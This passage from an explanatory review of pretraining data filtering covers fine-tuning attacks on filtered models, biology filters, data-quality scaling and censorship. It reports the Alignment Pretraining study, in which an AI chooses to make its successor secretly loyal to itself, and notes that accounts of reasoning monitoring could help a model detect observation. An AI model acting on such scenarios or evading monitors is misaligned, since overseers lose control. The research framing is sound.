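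As a partial test, they attacked an unfiltered and a filtered model from Maini and colleagues. After both were fine-tuned on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing worked examples of compliance. This fits the hypothesis, but these models were a quarter of the size of the biology models and used a different corpus and a different kind of filter, which could also matter.

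For a better test, researchers would train four models on the same corpus: one unfiltered, one without virology, one without toxic text, and one without either. They would then run the same attacks on all four. They would also need to separate precision from rarity, since the hypothesis combines them. They could plant a precise fact in thousands of documents and a vague habit, such as an odd way of flattering the reader, in only a few. If filtering removed the rare habit as thoroughly as it removes rare facts, rarity would be the better explanation.

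Until someone runs such a test, developers shouldn't cite the biology results as evidence that filtering out abuse makes a model well behaved. Even if a filter removes knowledge well, that doesn't establish how well the model refuses requests, and the token-filtering experiments gave mixed results on refusal.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Training data also contains a great deal about AI, from science fiction villains to research papers on deceptive models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this material teaches models to misbehave. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on ordinary data. The second trained on data filtered with keyword lists, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which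 an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI makes the bad choice in one model's documents and the good choice in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the questions drawn from articles, but not the scenarios in the questions drawn from textbooks.

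| Model | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, but good examples helped far more. On the article questions, the ordinary model scored close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it had hardly any preference. The strong effect on the textbook questions suggests that the models learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. However, both sets of questions were based on writing about AI safety, and the same language model wrote them all.

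The difference persisted after identical fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, which resembles what Li and colleagues saw with toxic text. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base training also worked, so a developer could try this on an existing model.

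Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model given good examples throughout training dropped 11 points on both a science test and a test of physical common sense. Removing AI discussion lowered the average score by only about one point.

The main objection is that choosing the better of two written options is weak evidence that a model will behave well. These models were too weak for long tasks with tools, where misbehaviour would matter most, and they may have learned which answer suits a story about a good AI without acquiring a stable tendency to act that way. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are simple. They also trained only one model of each kind and didn't use the reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on. Good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training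 on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely.

Together, these studies suggest that adding or rewriting text works better than deleting it when the goal is to change a model's propensities. Tice and colleagues still see a use for deleting detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. Deletion here would remove knowledge, although the worry is about what the model would choose to do with it.

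### Useful biology and dangerous biology

A biology filter also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to ask for it. Anthropic's researchers had reported the one-third cut in weapons-related scores, but the company later decided that filtering wasn't the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. It found that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect, and it expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, partly because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak.

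O'Brien and colleagues had found almost the opposite: filtering left weapons-related scores near chance on the harder version of the test, with little loss of school and college biology. Both findings could be right, since a model can pass a college exam and still be a poor assistant to a virologist, and removing facts from a small model may be easier than removing practical ability from a very capable one that can search for what it lacks. In its explanation, Anthropic gave no figures for either the danger removed or the usefulness lost. It also didn't say how elaborate the filters were or whether it replaced the removed text with ordinary biology, which can limit the loss of usefulness.

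To measure the trade-off in filtering, a developer would have to train models on data filtered at several strengths and publish how much each model still helps with dangerous tasks and with closely related legitimate ones. Suppose a narrow filter lowered the score on dangerous tasks by 5 points and the score on legitimate ones by 1, while a broad filter lowered them by 30 and 20. The broad filter might be worth using for an open-weight model but not for a closed one. School and college exams can't measure help with the legitimate tasks, so working biologists would have to write the tests.

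Another argument against filtering is that good monitoring would make it unnecessary, and companies have to monitor their models anyway because the models can look up dangerous material. This is persuasive only if the monitoring rarely fails and nobody steals the weights, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

A developer can get around the trade-off by offering two models. It pretrains the first on filtered data and gives it to nearly everyone. This model might know biology up to the first year of a doctorate. The developer then trains a copy on the removed text and offers that only to registered users, such as biologists. The ease of restoring removed knowledge helps attackers, but it also means that training the copy should take far less computation than a second pretraining run.

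A second model for trusted users should be better than a separate database at tasks that depend on broad familiarity with a subject, because it has learned the material and doesn't have to look up each passage. But it is also a more valuable target for thieves, and the developer can't remove single documents from it. Someone must decide who qualifies for access, which could exclude students and scientists outside well-known institutions. The developer must also keep the second model on its own servers, even if it publishes the first.

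### When more data beats better data

Filtering for quality has a different purpose, but Mohri's *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* raises the question of whether large models will need filters at all. The study measures the value of a dataset *D* by the lowest error any model can reach with it, whatever the cost:

*L*\*(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of loss(*D*, *M*, *N*)

where *M* is the model's size and *N* the number of training steps. The loss is the error in predicting general text from three collections. Mohri took a random sample of Common Crawl with 670 million tokens and compared it with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did best with filtered data. Once the models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, often reading the same text many times, the unfiltered sample beat all five.

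Some junk data even helped larger models. Mohri added documents with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original sample. These documents hurt a model with 15 million parameters but helped one with 330 million, although the largest addition had not yet helped by the time training ended. Scrambled text still contains information about which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

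Larger samples needed more training before unfiltered data outperformed filtered data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass through the smallest sample and about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. For a 240-trillion-token crawl, Mohri estimates that unfiltered data would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest training run in the study's estimates. This figure is extrapolated far beyond the small samples tested, and it leaves out synthetic text, later fine-tuning and mixture-of-experts models.

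Safety filters may still be useful despite this result. Mohri asks which data makes a model best at predicting text in general, whereas a safety filter is meant to make the model worse at one subject. A safety filter should also reduce general ability much less, since O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list removed about 8% of the documents, while the strictest quality filter removed 98% of the text.

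Large models can apparently learn from very poor text, which is a worry for anyone building a safety filter. A large model may learn something useful from fragments of a protocol in a badly copied forum post, where a small model might learn nothing. The dangerous text that a filter misses could therefore matter more as models grow.

Dropping quality filters would also make safety filtering harder. The safety filter would have to process nearly 50 times as much text as the strictest quality filter leaves. Only 28% of the sample passed the English-language filter, so a safety classifier trained on English couldn't classify most of the text well. A developer who follows Mohri's advice should retest the safety filter on the new pool before relying on its old error rates.

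### The same tools in a censor's hands

The method that removes virology from a corpus can also remove politically awkward facts. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* argues that this is already happening. It cites press reports that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material from their training data and build lists of forbidden keywords, and that the Communist Party's official newspaper has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Western models also give more censored answers in simplified Chinese, because the state has already censored the Chinese text available for training.

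The strongest reply is that research on safety filters adds little to a censor's power. Keyword lists are old, and a government can ban a foreign model. Filtering a pretraining corpus is also the most expensive and least flexible method. The same paper rates filtering as somewhat harder to change than fine-tuning and much harder than instructions added when the model runs. Its examples show governments and companies using those cheaper methods. Chinese regulators reportedly require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

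This reply is good but incomplete. Users of an open-weight model can often train away a refusal. Filtering is valuable for safety because it is harder to undo this way, and a censor would value it for the same reason. Political facts are easier to restore than laboratory skill, since a user can inform a model of an event by pasting a single article into the prompt. But the user has to know about the event to look for the article, so filtering would most harm people who don't know what is missing.

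The paper doesn't call for an end to this research, because models without safeguards would also do serious harm. It recommends competition between models, tests for suppressed information that cover many countries, and disclosure of training methods and data, at least to independent auditors.

Public records of what a filter targeted, and how much it removed from each source and language, would help outsiders work out why a model can't describe, say, a protest. The filter may have removed the reports, the corpus may never have included them, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse. If a pathogen filter removed 1% of scientific papers but 30% of news from one country, the difference would need an explanation. Outsiders could also compare paired models, one trained with the filter and one without, to check whether the filter had changed the answers to political questions.

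No public record would stop a government that orders censorship openly, and a dishonest developer could publish a false record. Existing disclosure rules wouldn't reliably expose a false record, because the public summaries require little detail and the fuller documentation goes only to authorities. A record also can't show what a state removed from the web before anyone crawled it. To detect those removals, outsiders need to compare the corpus with independent archives and ask models about the same events in several languages.
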